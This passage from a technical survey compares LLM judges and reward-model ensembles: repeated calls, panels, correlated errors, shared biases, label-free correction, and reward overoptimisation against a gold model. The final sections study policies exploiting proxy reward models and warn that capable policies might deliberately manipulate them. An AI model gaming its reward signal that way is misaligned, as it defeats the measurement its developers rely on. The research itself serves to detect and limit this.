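| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8 | 73.0 | 74.8 | 76.8 | 77.1 | 77.7 | 78.6 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3 | 60.8 | 65.4 | 68.1 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 71.4 |

Using eight calls instead of one adds 9.8 points for the largest model and 19.1 for the smallest. Three calls give over two thirds of the gain for each model. The largest model's 95% intervals are ±2.1 points at one call and ±1.8 at eight, so random variation in which items were chosen can't explain its gain.

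Accuracy rises in every domain, but least in Safety, where a single call already does well.

| Domain | GPT-5.4, 1 call | GPT-5.4, 8 calls | Gain | Nano, 1 call | Nano, 8 calls | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 76.4 | 86.7 | 10.3 | 45.6 | 67.9 | 22.3 |
| Focus | 70.1 | 81.8 | 11.7 | 51.0 | 74.5 | 23.5 |
| Math | 61.2 | 74.9 | 13.7 | 45.1 | 61.2 | 16.1 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 34.0 | 44.7 | 10.7 | 26.3 | 42.4 | 16.1 |
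| Safety | 87.3 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 74.9 | 87.6 | 12.7 |

The researchers also added one sentence to the judge's prompt about what matters in the item's domain, such as valid reasoning in Math. This raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3.0 points with one call and 2.1 with eight. In both cases, the added sentence improved accuracy in more than 99.9% of paired resamples of the items. This method requires knowing the domain, which a benchmark supplies but a deployed system may have to guess.

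The paper's headline gain of 13.5 points reflects changes in the model, the prompt and the number of calls. It is the difference between eight calls to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with the added sentence and a single call to the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the same model and prompt, eight calls raised Sonnet's score from 72.3% to 82.7%, a gain close to that for GPT-5.4.

Haiku scores 85.8%, still below the 89.2% that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B would score on the same domains if every prompt counted equally. The judge leads by 12 points in Math and slightly in Factuality and Precise Instruction Following, but trails by 16 points in Focus, the largest domain. The Skywork model takes far less compute to run because it reads each response once and writes no explanation.

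### How averaging breaks ties

A judge that scores in whole numbers often gives two responses the same score even when its average over many calls would be higher for one of them. Suppose it gives response A a 9 on 40% of calls and response B a 9 on 10% of calls, and otherwise gives each an 8. With one call for each response, the scores tie 58% of the time, A leads 36% of the time and B leads 6%. With eight calls each, A's average is higher 88% of the time, B's is higher 4% of the time, and the averages tie 8% of the time.

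If A is the better response, accuracy under strict scoring rises from 36% with one call to 88% with eight. Some of that increase comes from the scoring rule. If a tie earned half a point, as a coin toss would on average, accuracy would be 65% with one call and 92% with eight.

For GPT-5.4, the share of tied items fell from 20.4% to 4.5%. These may be ties for the highest score.

| | 1 call | 8 calls |
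|---|---|---|
| Correct response alone at the top | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Tie for the top | 20.4% | 4.5% |
| Incorrect response alone at the top | 7.9% | 14.0% |
| Accuracy if every tie earned half a point | 81.9% | 83.8% |

Averaging made outright mistakes more common because it settled some ties in favour of a wrong response. Choosing at random in the same share of ties would have added at most 8 of the 9.8 points gained, assuming every tie was between the correct response and one other, or 4 points if all four responses tied each time. Averaging therefore does better than chance at separating tied responses, but the strict rule, which gives no credit for ties, makes its advantage look larger. RewardBench 2's own scoring gives half a point for a two-way tie, so a single-call judge trails by less on the public leaderboard than in this experiment.

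The effect of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, further supports this explanation. Averaging eight calls adds 9.8 points of accuracy at temperature 1 but 4.6 at temperature 0, where a judge mostly repeats the same whole number. Single-call accuracy is about the same at both settings. The extra randomness helps because a judge with no clear preference between 8 and 9 gives some of each, so its average falls between them.

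Majority votes, which count choices instead of averaging scores, produce smaller gains on another benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compiles results on both parts of the benchmark for J1, a family of judges trained to reason before deciding.

| Judge | Part of the benchmark | Single verdict | Majority of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Llama-8B | Human preference | 60.3 | 60.6 |
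| J1-Llama-8B | Correctness | 59.2 | 61.9 |
| J1-Llama-70B | Human preference | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| J1-Llama-70B | Correctness | 72.9 | 73.7 |

Combining 32 verdicts adds at most 2.7 points, while moving from the 8B to the 70B judge adds 6 to 14. J1's reasoning may already remove some of the noise that repeated calls would average out, so the difference from GPT-5.4 has more than one possible cause.

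### Repeated small-model calls against one larger model

OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* compares them by price. The unit is the price of one GPT-5.4 call per response. Eight calls cost 5.0 units rather than 8 because the provider charges for the prompt only once when a single request returns several answers.

| Judge | Calls | Cost | Accuracy |
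|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | 0.4 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1.0 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | 1.2 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | About 1.6 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | About 2.7 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 5.0 | 81.5 |

The costs for two and four calls can be calculated from the published figures for one and eight. At similar prices, repeated calls to the smaller model score higher. Eight mini calls beat two GPT-5.4 calls by 1.9 points and cost less. If a provider charges for the prompt on every call, eight mini calls would cost about as much as two GPT-5.4 calls and still score higher.

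A more expensive model is not always a better judge. With eight calls each, Claude Haiku scored 84.8% and the more expensive Claude Sonnet scored 82.7%. The experiment did not test spending the same money on a larger model that reasons at length before scoring.

### Several prompts for one small model

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* tested a prompt ensemble on 13 general language models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. Each model judged 1,313 items from four RewardBench 2 domains in four ways: rating responses one at a time, ranking all four together, comparing them in pairs, and using backward inference. In backward inference, the model is given only the response and guesses the instruction. The response's score depends on how many words the guess shares with the real instruction.

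A majority vote over the four methods did much worse than backward inference alone. Random guessing would score 25.

| Domain | Rating | Ranking | Pairs | Backward inference | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 19.5 | 27.3 | 24.2 | 59.6 | 32.5 |
| Factuality | 16.4 | 19.5 | 20.0 | 27.9 | 18.0 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 12.2 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 23.3 | 13.7 |
| Math | 21.2 | 19.1 | 17.5 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
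| Average | 17.3 | 21.0 | 19.7 | 34.5 | 20.4 |

The vote outscored backward inference in only 2 of the 52 model-domain combinations. It even fell below the four methods' average of 23.1.

Many scores are below chance because ties and unreadable answers count as wrong. Depending on the method, an average of 65% to 79% of outputs gave a usable verdict. Among those outputs, backward inference still scored highest at 40.2%, compared with 34.3% for ranking, so formatting problems don't explain its lead.

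The vote fails because backward inference has one vote and the three weaker methods have three. When only backward inference is right, the correct response gets one vote and can't win outright. Even two votes may only tie. On Focus, accuracy is about 60% for backward inference and 27%, 24% and 20% for the others. Assuming the methods err independently and wrong votes fall evenly on the three wrong responses, the vote would be 29% accurate with ties counted as wrong, or 36% with ties settled by a random draw. The actual figure was 32.5%.

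The three judging methods probably also share errors, since each asks the same model to assess quality directly. When they agree on a wrong response, they outvote backward inference three to one. The calculation shows that their weakness alone is enough to make the vote unreliable, and shared errors make it worse.

Using several methods might help more with larger models. Across six models of 12 to 32 billion parameters, backward inference averaged 70.3% on Focus and pairwise comparison 45.1%, but pairwise comparison scored higher on Math, at 36.1% to 26.3%. Using whichever of the two did better in each domain would raise the average from 37.2% to about 41%. Because this choice is based on the test results, the gain on new items could be smaller. An equal vote doesn't take advantage of these differences because it gives every method the same weight in every domain.

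Training helps small models much more than backward inference does. A Skywork reward model with 0.6 billion parameters averages 62.3% on the same four domains, while a general Qwen3 model of that size scores 36.3% with backward inference and 18.4% with the vote. The leaderboard gives partial credit for format failures, which slightly inflates the trained model's score but can't explain such a large gap.

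### Panels of different models

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing one large judge with a panel of smaller ones from different companies. They compared GPT-4 with a panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On question answering, each judge marked answers right or wrong against a reference answer. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with human markers beyond chance.

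| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets, at between a seventh and an eighth of the price. Its advantage over its best member was much smaller, and Haiku alone beat the panel on HotpotQA. GPT-4 was also a weak baseline with this prompt. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, which closed most of the gap with the panel.

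Verga and colleagues also had the judges rank nine language models and compared the results with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. The panel's rank correlation was 0.778 and Haiku's was 0.722, which means the panel agreed with Chatbot Arena on one more of the 36 pairs of models. The GPT-4 judge ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while people had ranked it fourth. Calling GPT-4 repeatedly can't remove such a preference for its own family, but adding judges from other companies can offset it.

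None of these tests used a reward benchmark. *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists scores of 86.7 on RewardBench and 64.9 on RewardBench 2 for GPT-4o as a single judge, and 97.8 and 86.5 for an 8B Skywork reward model. This model was trained on more data than the Skywork model that scored 84.1 in the RewardBench 2 paper. A panel would have to score almost 22 points above GPT-4o on RewardBench 2 to match the 8B model.

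*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* also tested a mixture of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, with eight calls to each. The mixture gave GPT-5.4 more weight when mini's scores for a response varied widely. It scored 83.2% on the items used to tune it, with about 91% of the weight on GPT-5.4, and 80.2% on held-out items. GPT-5.4 alone scored 81.5% on the full set. The held-out sample of about 340 items had a margin of error of 4.2 points, which is too large to show that mixing lowered accuracy, but the result suggests that the gain on the tuning items came partly from tuning. Two models from the same company may also be too similar for combining them to help.

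*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) contrasts Verga and colleagues' panel, whose judges score independently, with ChatEval, whose judges have assigned personas and debate over several turns before the system combines their verdicts. Debate may let one judge correct another's oversight, but it may also spread a persuasive mistake.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, trained a single 14B judge on records of strong judges deliberating, to avoid running a debate for every judgement. They report that it outperforms specialised judges of up to 70B on four benchmarks. Those rivals are also single judges, so the result is stronger evidence that a panel is a useful source of training data than that a panel's verdict beats its best member's.

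### When a vote should beat its best member

When three judges choose between two responses, the majority vote differs from the best judge's choice only when the other two judges both choose the other response. The vote is therefore more accurate than the best judge if and only if the other two are right in more than half of those cases. A developer can count these cases on labelled data without assuming anything about whether the judges' errors are independent.

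If the errors are independent, the members' accuracies settle the matter. Let the best judge have accuracy $p_1$ and the others $p_2$ and $p_3$. The vote beats the best judge when

$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} < \frac{p_2}{1-p_2}\cdot\frac{p_3}{1-p_3}$$

A panel of three judges can outperform its strongest member if the other two have 70% accuracy and the strongest has no more than 84%. If the other two have 60% accuracy, the limit is 69%. If the two weaker judges always make the same mistakes, they decide every vote, and the panel is only as accurate as they are. The results of Verga and colleagues loosely fit this pattern. Their panel did worse than Haiku on the dataset where Haiku had its largest lead over the other members.

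Weights can protect a strong member. For independent judges choosing among $m$ responses, with wrong votes spread evenly, the best weight for a judge with accuracy $p$ is

$$w = \log\frac{(m-1)\,p}{1-p}$$

A judge that only guesses gets a weight of zero. With the rounded Focus accuracies, backward inference gets a weight of 1.50 and the other three methods get 0.10, −0.05 and −0.29. Even together, the other three cannot outweigh it, so the best weighted vote always follows backward inference. Estimating the weights requires labelled items, which a developer could also use to pick the best single judge.

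Language-model judges are far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth about two independent ones. Choosing a panel only by individual accuracy can therefore produce a group of strong judges that make the same mistakes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) searched 32 judges for better panels of five or seven, using three language-inference tasks and one toxicity task. They started with the most accurate judges and replaced at most two. The judges they removed ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy, and the replacements between 15th and 32nd.

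The new panels made more varied errors than the original ones and were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. Because they were selected from many possible panels, accuracy gains of this size could be due to luck and need checking on new items. On a task where one judge is much more accurate than the rest, even a well-chosen panel may still be less accurate than that judge.

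## Observed agreement and shared errors among reward models

Researchers can give many models the same labelled questions and measure how similar their errors are, without training a policy. The largest such audits tested general language models, so their results apply more directly to panels of judges than to ensembles of trained reward models.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* is the closest of these audits to a reward-model benchmark. In it, nine language models from seven families judged 1,000 response pairs from the first RewardBench. The study marks each verdict as right or wrong and computes the correlation between two judges' marks (the phi coefficient $\varphi$), which averaged 0.44 over all 36 pairs of judges. With this average, the formula for the effective number of members gives $9/(1+8\times0.44)$, or 1.99 votes. The majority vote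 was right on 92.7% of the response pairs, and the best single judge on 95.5%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on 99.5%.

The same nine judges were worth between 2.18 and 2.48 independent votes on three tests of natural language inference, which involves deciding, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. Changing the prompt's wording or the temperature made almost no difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average correlation on one test from 0.39 to 0.46.

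On that test, judges from different families were only slightly less correlated than judges from the same family, with average correlations of 0.39 and about 0.44. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on the other, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Some of the excess may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. This measure suits tests like RewardBench 2, where most items have three wrong responses, but not tests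 with only two responses per item, where two models that are both wrong always agree.

Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company, shared an architecture, or were more accurate. Even models from different companies may not be distinct. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

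Accurate models agree often by chance, because both are usually right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure that adjusts for this:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If the two models in the example matched on 91% of questions, $k$ would be 0.5. For equally accurate models, $k$ equals $\varphi$. Goel and colleagues refine the measure to use the models' answer probabilities and treat different wrong answers as disagreement.

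Goel and colleagues used this refined measure to compare 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. A panel built from the strongest available models will therefore tend to contain models that make similar mistakes. They also found that each of nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. The correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 after they controlled for the judged models' accuracy.

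The *BaseReward* results allow a rough estimate of how correlated the errors of trained reward models are. If the ensemble's two original members were equally accurate and their errors were normally distributed on pairs of equal difficulty, the ensemble's gains over its average member would imply an error correlation of about 0.45 to 0.65. At that level, averaging helps, but the benefit of adding members is limited.

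### When every member is wrong

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studies how often every model fails on the same question. If this happens on a share $\beta$ of questions, no vote or other rule that outputs one of the models' answers can have an accuracy above $1-\beta$.

Prediction averaging also fails on a pair when every member scores the worse response higher, because that response then has the higher mean. With three or more responses, averaging can succeed where every member fails. Suppose response B is best, one member scores A, B and C as 3, 2 and 0, and another scores them as 0, 2 and 3. Neither ranks B first, but B has the highest mean. On most RewardBench 2 items, averaging can therefore select a correct response that no member ranked first, while a vote on the members' first choices cannot.

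Chen proves that pairwise correlations can't determine $\beta$. They can't determine the accuracy of a vote either. The table below shows two possible ensembles of three members, tested on 100 pairs. In both ensembles, every member is 80% accurate and every pair of members has a correlation of 0.375.

| | Ensemble 1 | Ensemble 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three members wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 30 |
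| Exactly one wrong | 30 | 0 |
| None wrong | 60 | 70 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 90% | 70% |
| Limit, $1-\beta$ | 90% | 100% |

Voting scores 10 points higher than the members in the first ensemble and 10 points lower in the second. An effective number of votes calculated from $\varphi$ therefore summarizes only how alike the members are. To find out how well a vote will do, a developer has to run it on labelled items.

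In Chen's data, 67 language models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). The best model solved 83.6%, so perfect selection among the models' answers could have added at most 11.2 points. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.1% to 2.3% of the problems. The observed rate is uncertain because there were only 17 joint failures (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%).

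*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) found that a statistical model of the same kind fit the simultaneous errors of 12 language models well. The two findings are compatible, because that study used fewer models and multiple-choice medical questions. In Chen's data, the pairwise prediction was accurate for two models but worsened as the group grew.

Joint failure also depended on the question format. Chen found no joint failures among 52 models on 130 multiple-choice science questions, but when models had to answer 79 questions from the same test without seeing the options, all of them failed on 10. Comparing given responses is closer to multiple choice, so joint failure may be rarer for reward models than for models solving open problems. Still, all nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items in one of the inference tests.

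Chen also warns against confusing two kinds of correlation. On the mathematics problems, the correlation between right-or-wrong results ($\varphi$) averaged 0.53, but the correlation between the continuous variables assumed to underlie them was 0.78. The benefit of averaging predictions depends on the correlation between errors in the scores, so putting $\varphi$ into the variance formula can overstate that benefit.

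### Difficulty, wrong labels and the gain that remains

Models' results can be correlated even without a shared bias, because some items are harder than others. Suppose judges err independently on each item, with a 5% chance of being wrong on easy items and 45% on hard ones, and half the items are hard. Each judge is 75% accurate, and the correlation between two judges' results is 0.21. By the formula, nine judges count as only 3.3 independent votes, and no number of judges can count as more than 4.7. But a majority vote of nine is 81% accurate, and accuracy approaches 100% as more judges join, because each judge is more likely to be right than wrong on every item.

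Wrong labels have a similar effect, because accurate judges all appear to fail on the mislabeled items. If 5% of a benchmark's pairs have the wrong label and each judge makes independent errors on 5% of pairs, the measured correlation is 0.45, about the same as the 0.44 for the nine judges on RewardBench. But wrong labels are unlikely to explain the whole RewardBench result, because the best judge agreed with the labels on 28 more pairs than the panel did.

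*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* controls for difficulty using inference tests in which 100 people had labelled every item. The study grouped items by how much people disagreed and shuffled each judge's errors within each group. This reduced the average correlation between judges' errors from 0.39 to 0.06, so human disagreement explains only a small part of the correlation.

The study's human comparison shows that difficulty can still have a large effect. The study drew ten labels per item at random from the human answers, so the simulated annotators were independent on any given item, yet the ten were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes. This reduction comes from differences between items, which may also explain part of the language models' shortfall.

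Human disagreement is also an imperfect guide to which items are hard for language models, because an item can be easy for people and hard for every model in a panel. Whether the models still lean towards the right answer matters more for averaging than whether this is called difficulty or shared error.

An ensemble can improve accuracy when its members' errors are moderately correlated and the members are about equally accurate. Chen compared three answers from the best model, whose errors had a correlation of 0.80, with answers from three different models of similar accuracy, whose errors had a correlation of 0.42. Combining the different models was 2.7 points more accurate on average, and more accurate in all 60 splits of the data. On mathematics, where the different models were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

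Matching the members' accuracy is important. Chen also tried every trio from a pool of 15 models without matching their accuracy. On average, the majority vote was 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on a hard test and 2 points less accurate on an easier one. A varied ensemble can therefore be less accurate than its best member even when its members' errors are less correlated.

### Biases that trained reward models share

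Audits of reward models show which mistakes recur. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models. Three were Skywork models that differed in size or base model, one came from Ai2, and one was an older model built on DeBERTa, a smaller type of language model.

All five reward models preferred confident wording, even when the answer was wrong. They tended to score an incorrect answer lower when the researchers added the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Adding the same opening to correct answers reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. People may reasonably prefer a direct answer when it is correct, but a reward model makes a mistake if it scores a confident wrong answer above a hesitant correct one. Averaging the five models' scores would not remove this bias, because they all share it.

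The direction of length bias differed between models. For each mathematics problem, Fein and colleagues compared an incorrect solution with two correct ones, one averaging 171 words and the other 477. The DeBERTa model chose the correct solution more often when it was long, while several newer models chose it less often. The researchers suggest that training data designed to discourage padding had overcorrected the newer models. Combining old and new models might cancel some of this bias, but an ensemble of only newer models would probably keep it.

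The base model is another source of shared bias. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models from RewardBench, all built on Llama or Gemma. They had each model score every possible one-token answer to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love".

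To test whether different preference data caused the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, researchers trained both on identical data with identical settings. The difference was largest early in training and then narrowed. It remained after 77,000 preference pairs from one dataset and took about 100,000 pairs from another to become small. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. One-word answers are an unusual test, and neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer, so the result shows a shared leaning but doesn't measure how much it harms accuracy.

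Reward models near the top of a leaderboard often start from the same base. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, Ai2's 70B model and the Skywork model that scored highest in the 2025 RewardBench 2 paper all start from Llama 3.1. An ensemble of the three would combine different training data and model sizes, but it could keep any bias that comes from Llama.

| Bias | Where it appears | Likely effect of averaging |
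|---|---|---|
| Preferring confident wording | All five models that Fein and colleagues tested | The bias remains |
| Favouring or penalising length | Direction differs between older and newer models | Some cancellation in a mixed ensemble, little among similar newer models |
| Favouring certain values | Differs between Llama, Gemma and Qwen bases | Remains within one base, weakens across bases |

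Mixing base models can make a leaning less pronounced, but the average is not necessarily neutral. If two base models favour relationship words to different degrees, their average still favours those words. Christian and colleagues found that Qwen favours them even more strongly than Gemma does, so adding a Qwen model to a Gemma ensemble could strengthen the leaning.

### Disagreement as a warning

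A developer can use disagreement among judges to decide which items to check. In one of the inference tests in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of them. On the other 681, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Sending every disputed item to human raters would have caught about 251 of the panel's 280 errors. But the raters would have had to check more than two thirds of the items, and they would have missed the 29 errors on which the judges were unanimous.

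In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built an ensemble of reward models from one pretrained language model, using resampled data and different starting values for the final layer. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but disagreement among its members was only weakly related to error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because all of them came from the same pretrained model.

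The problem is easier to see in an ensemble of linear heads on one frozen backbone. Each head gives the score $r_i(x,y) = w_i^\top z(x,y)$, where $z$ is the backbone's representation of the text and $w_i$ is the head's weights. For a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, let $d = z(x,y^+) - z(x,y^-)$. The variance of the heads' margins is then

$$\mathrm{Var}_i(w_i^\top d) = d^\top C d$$

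where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the heads' weights. Disagreement therefore depends on how the backbone represents the two responses and on how much the heads differ in the weights they give to that difference.

If the backbone represents a correct and an incorrect response almost identically, every head gives them nearly the same score, and the heads hardly disagree. If the backbone represents a misleading feature, such as confident wording, and responses with that feature are consistently preferred in the training data, every head learns a similar positive weight for it. The heads then agree on the wrong response. They disagree most about features that are rare in the training data or inconsistently preferred there.

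Heads on one backbone can disagree about an unfamiliar response, but they often agree about features the backbone has missed and patterns they learned from the same data. Linear heads trained on the same data may not disagree even about unfamiliar responses. With the usual penalty on large weights, the Bradley-Terry loss has a single minimum, so heads with the same data and penalty reach the same weights if training runs to completion.

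Experiments by Fein and colleagues suggest that this applies to real biases. They found a direction in each reward model's final representation that separated hedged answers from direct ones. Removing that direction before the scoring head reduced the bias in all five models. A second head trained on the same representation and preferences would probably use that direction too.

Low disagreement within an ensemble can be hard to interpret. For the ten-head ensemble from *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, the variance of the margins on RewardBench was far lower for reasoning pairs than for chat pairs, perhaps because the backbone represents two nearly identical pieces of code in almost the same way. The heads would then disagree little whether or not their mean picked the right version. The variances alone don't show that disagreement is higher where the mean is wrong.

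Uncertainty can still be useful for deciding when to use a stronger, more expensive judge. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) proposes using a cheap reward model for most pairs and sending the uncertain ones to a stronger judge. On reward-model benchmarks, this was more accurate than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty, so this approach does not require an ensemble. *RewardUQ* found similar calibration for ensemble and single-head methods.

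### CARE and correction without labels

Judges' scores can move together because of shared biases as well as quality, and in *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two. They assume that each score reflects true quality, one or more hidden influences such as response length, and noise specific to that judge. Their method estimates these influences from how the judges' scores vary together over many items, without using correct answers.

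Weighting the judges' scores can remove a bias that affects some judges more than others. Suppose that one judge's score is $q + 0.8c$ and another's is $q + 0.4c$, where $q$ is quality and $c$ is the effect of confident wording. Doubling the second score and subtracting the first leaves $q$. But if both scores are $q + 0.8c$, no weighting can remove $c$ without also removing $q$.

CARE has two versions, which rely on different assumptions:

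- **CARE-SVD** assumes normally distributed scores. It takes the strongest influence common to the judges as quality and weights each judge by its link to that influence. The hidden influences must be independent and must affect the judges in sufficiently different patterns.
- **CARE-Tensor** divides the judges into three groups. Once quality and the hidden biases are fixed, the scores in one group must be independent of those in the others. It then uses averages of products of scores from all three groups to separate the influences.

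Afrin and Shihab show that distinguishing shared error from quality requires either outside evidence or an assumption about the error's form, and CARE relies on assumptions. Zhao and colleagues prove that, when their assumptions hold, the scores are enough to separate quality from the hidden influences, though a further rule is needed to identify which is quality. The assumptions can fail, for example if every judge responds more strongly to confident wording than to quality, in which case CARE-SVD may misidentify confidence as quality. When this is a concern, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples to check which influence is quality.

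CARE was tested on 12 datasets with groups of 11 to 20 language models, each with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The headline result is that CARE-SVD reduced error by 26.8% relative to a majority vote on one dataset. Relative to the plain mean, it reduced error by 9% on that dataset and by 5% to 33% across the six datasets with numerical ratings, about 15% on average.

On the six classification and preference datasets, CARE-Tensor was 1.3 to 13.1 points more accurate than the plain mean, while CARE-SVD did worse than the mean on three of the six. A developer without labelled examples would have to choose between the two versions by judging which one's assumptions were more plausible.

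Zhao and colleagues also tested a known bias by adding a fake citation to each response and measuring how much its combined score changed. On a scale of 1 to 10, the average change was 0.33 points with the plain mean and 0.23 with CARE-SVD, which reduced the effect by about 30%.

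## Experiments that optimise against an ensemble

Audits of shared error use responses that researchers collected in advance. Selecting answers or training a policy with the ensemble's score tests more directly whether an ensemble is harder to exploit than a single reward model. Most of the experiments described here date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are small by current standards.

### A gold reward model in place of human raters

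Measuring true quality under optimisation takes far more ratings than people can supply. One best-of-N experiment by Coste and colleagues involved 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, or 12.5 million answers in all. Gao and colleagues introduced a way round this in 2022, in work published in 2023. A large "gold" reward model takes the place of human raters, both in labelling the training data and in measuring the result:

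1. The gold model, which has 6 billion parameters, scores pairs of responses and labels the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred.
2. The researchers train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labelled pairs.
3. They optimise a policy against one of the smaller models, using best-of-N or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that changes the policy in small steps.
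4. They track the gold model's score for the policy's responses, which plays no part in the optimisation.

As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

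Here $\alpha$ sets the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ sets how quickly that rate falls. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score under best-of-N peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which takes about 150 candidates. With 22,000 candidates, $d$ is 3 and the gold score falls to 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

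A fixed test set can't reveal this decline because its responses don't depend on the reward model under test. For example, Coste and colleagues found that among five reward models that differed only in their seed, the one with the worst validation loss did not overoptimise, while some with better losses did.

Gao and colleagues attribute the $\beta$ term mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. An ensemble can also reduce $\beta$, but only if its members make different mistakes on these unfamiliar responses.

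The policy's size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. But Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for policies capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

Researchers still use the design with larger models. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B gold model and reward models of 0.6B to 4B, and their scaling law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

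### Cautious rules against the plain mean

In 2023, Coste and colleagues used a gold model to compare three ways of combining five reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and their policy had 1.4 billion. The members of each ensemble had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The researchers also trained ensembles on data with 25% of the gold model's labels flipped, to imitate disagreement among human raters.

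With best-of-N and ensemble members of 44 million parameters each, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) beat the average single reward model. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with flipped labels, although the paper's abstract gives the largest gain as 70%. With flipped labels, optimising against the mean still led to overoptimisation, but using the minimum or the variance penalty did not.

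The percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero. Win rates are clearer because they give the share of prompts on which the gold model scored the ensemble's response above a single reward model's, so 50% means no advantage. In the flipped-label experiment with the 75% gain, the win rate was only about 58% for each rule. The table below gives win rates for the smallest and largest members, also with flipped labels.

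| Method and member size | Mean | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-N, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Adding a variance penalty to the mean raises its win rate by 7 to 8 points under PPO and by less than 4 under best-of-N, so the choice of rule matters more under PPO. With the smallest ensemble members, averaging gives almost no advantage under PPO.

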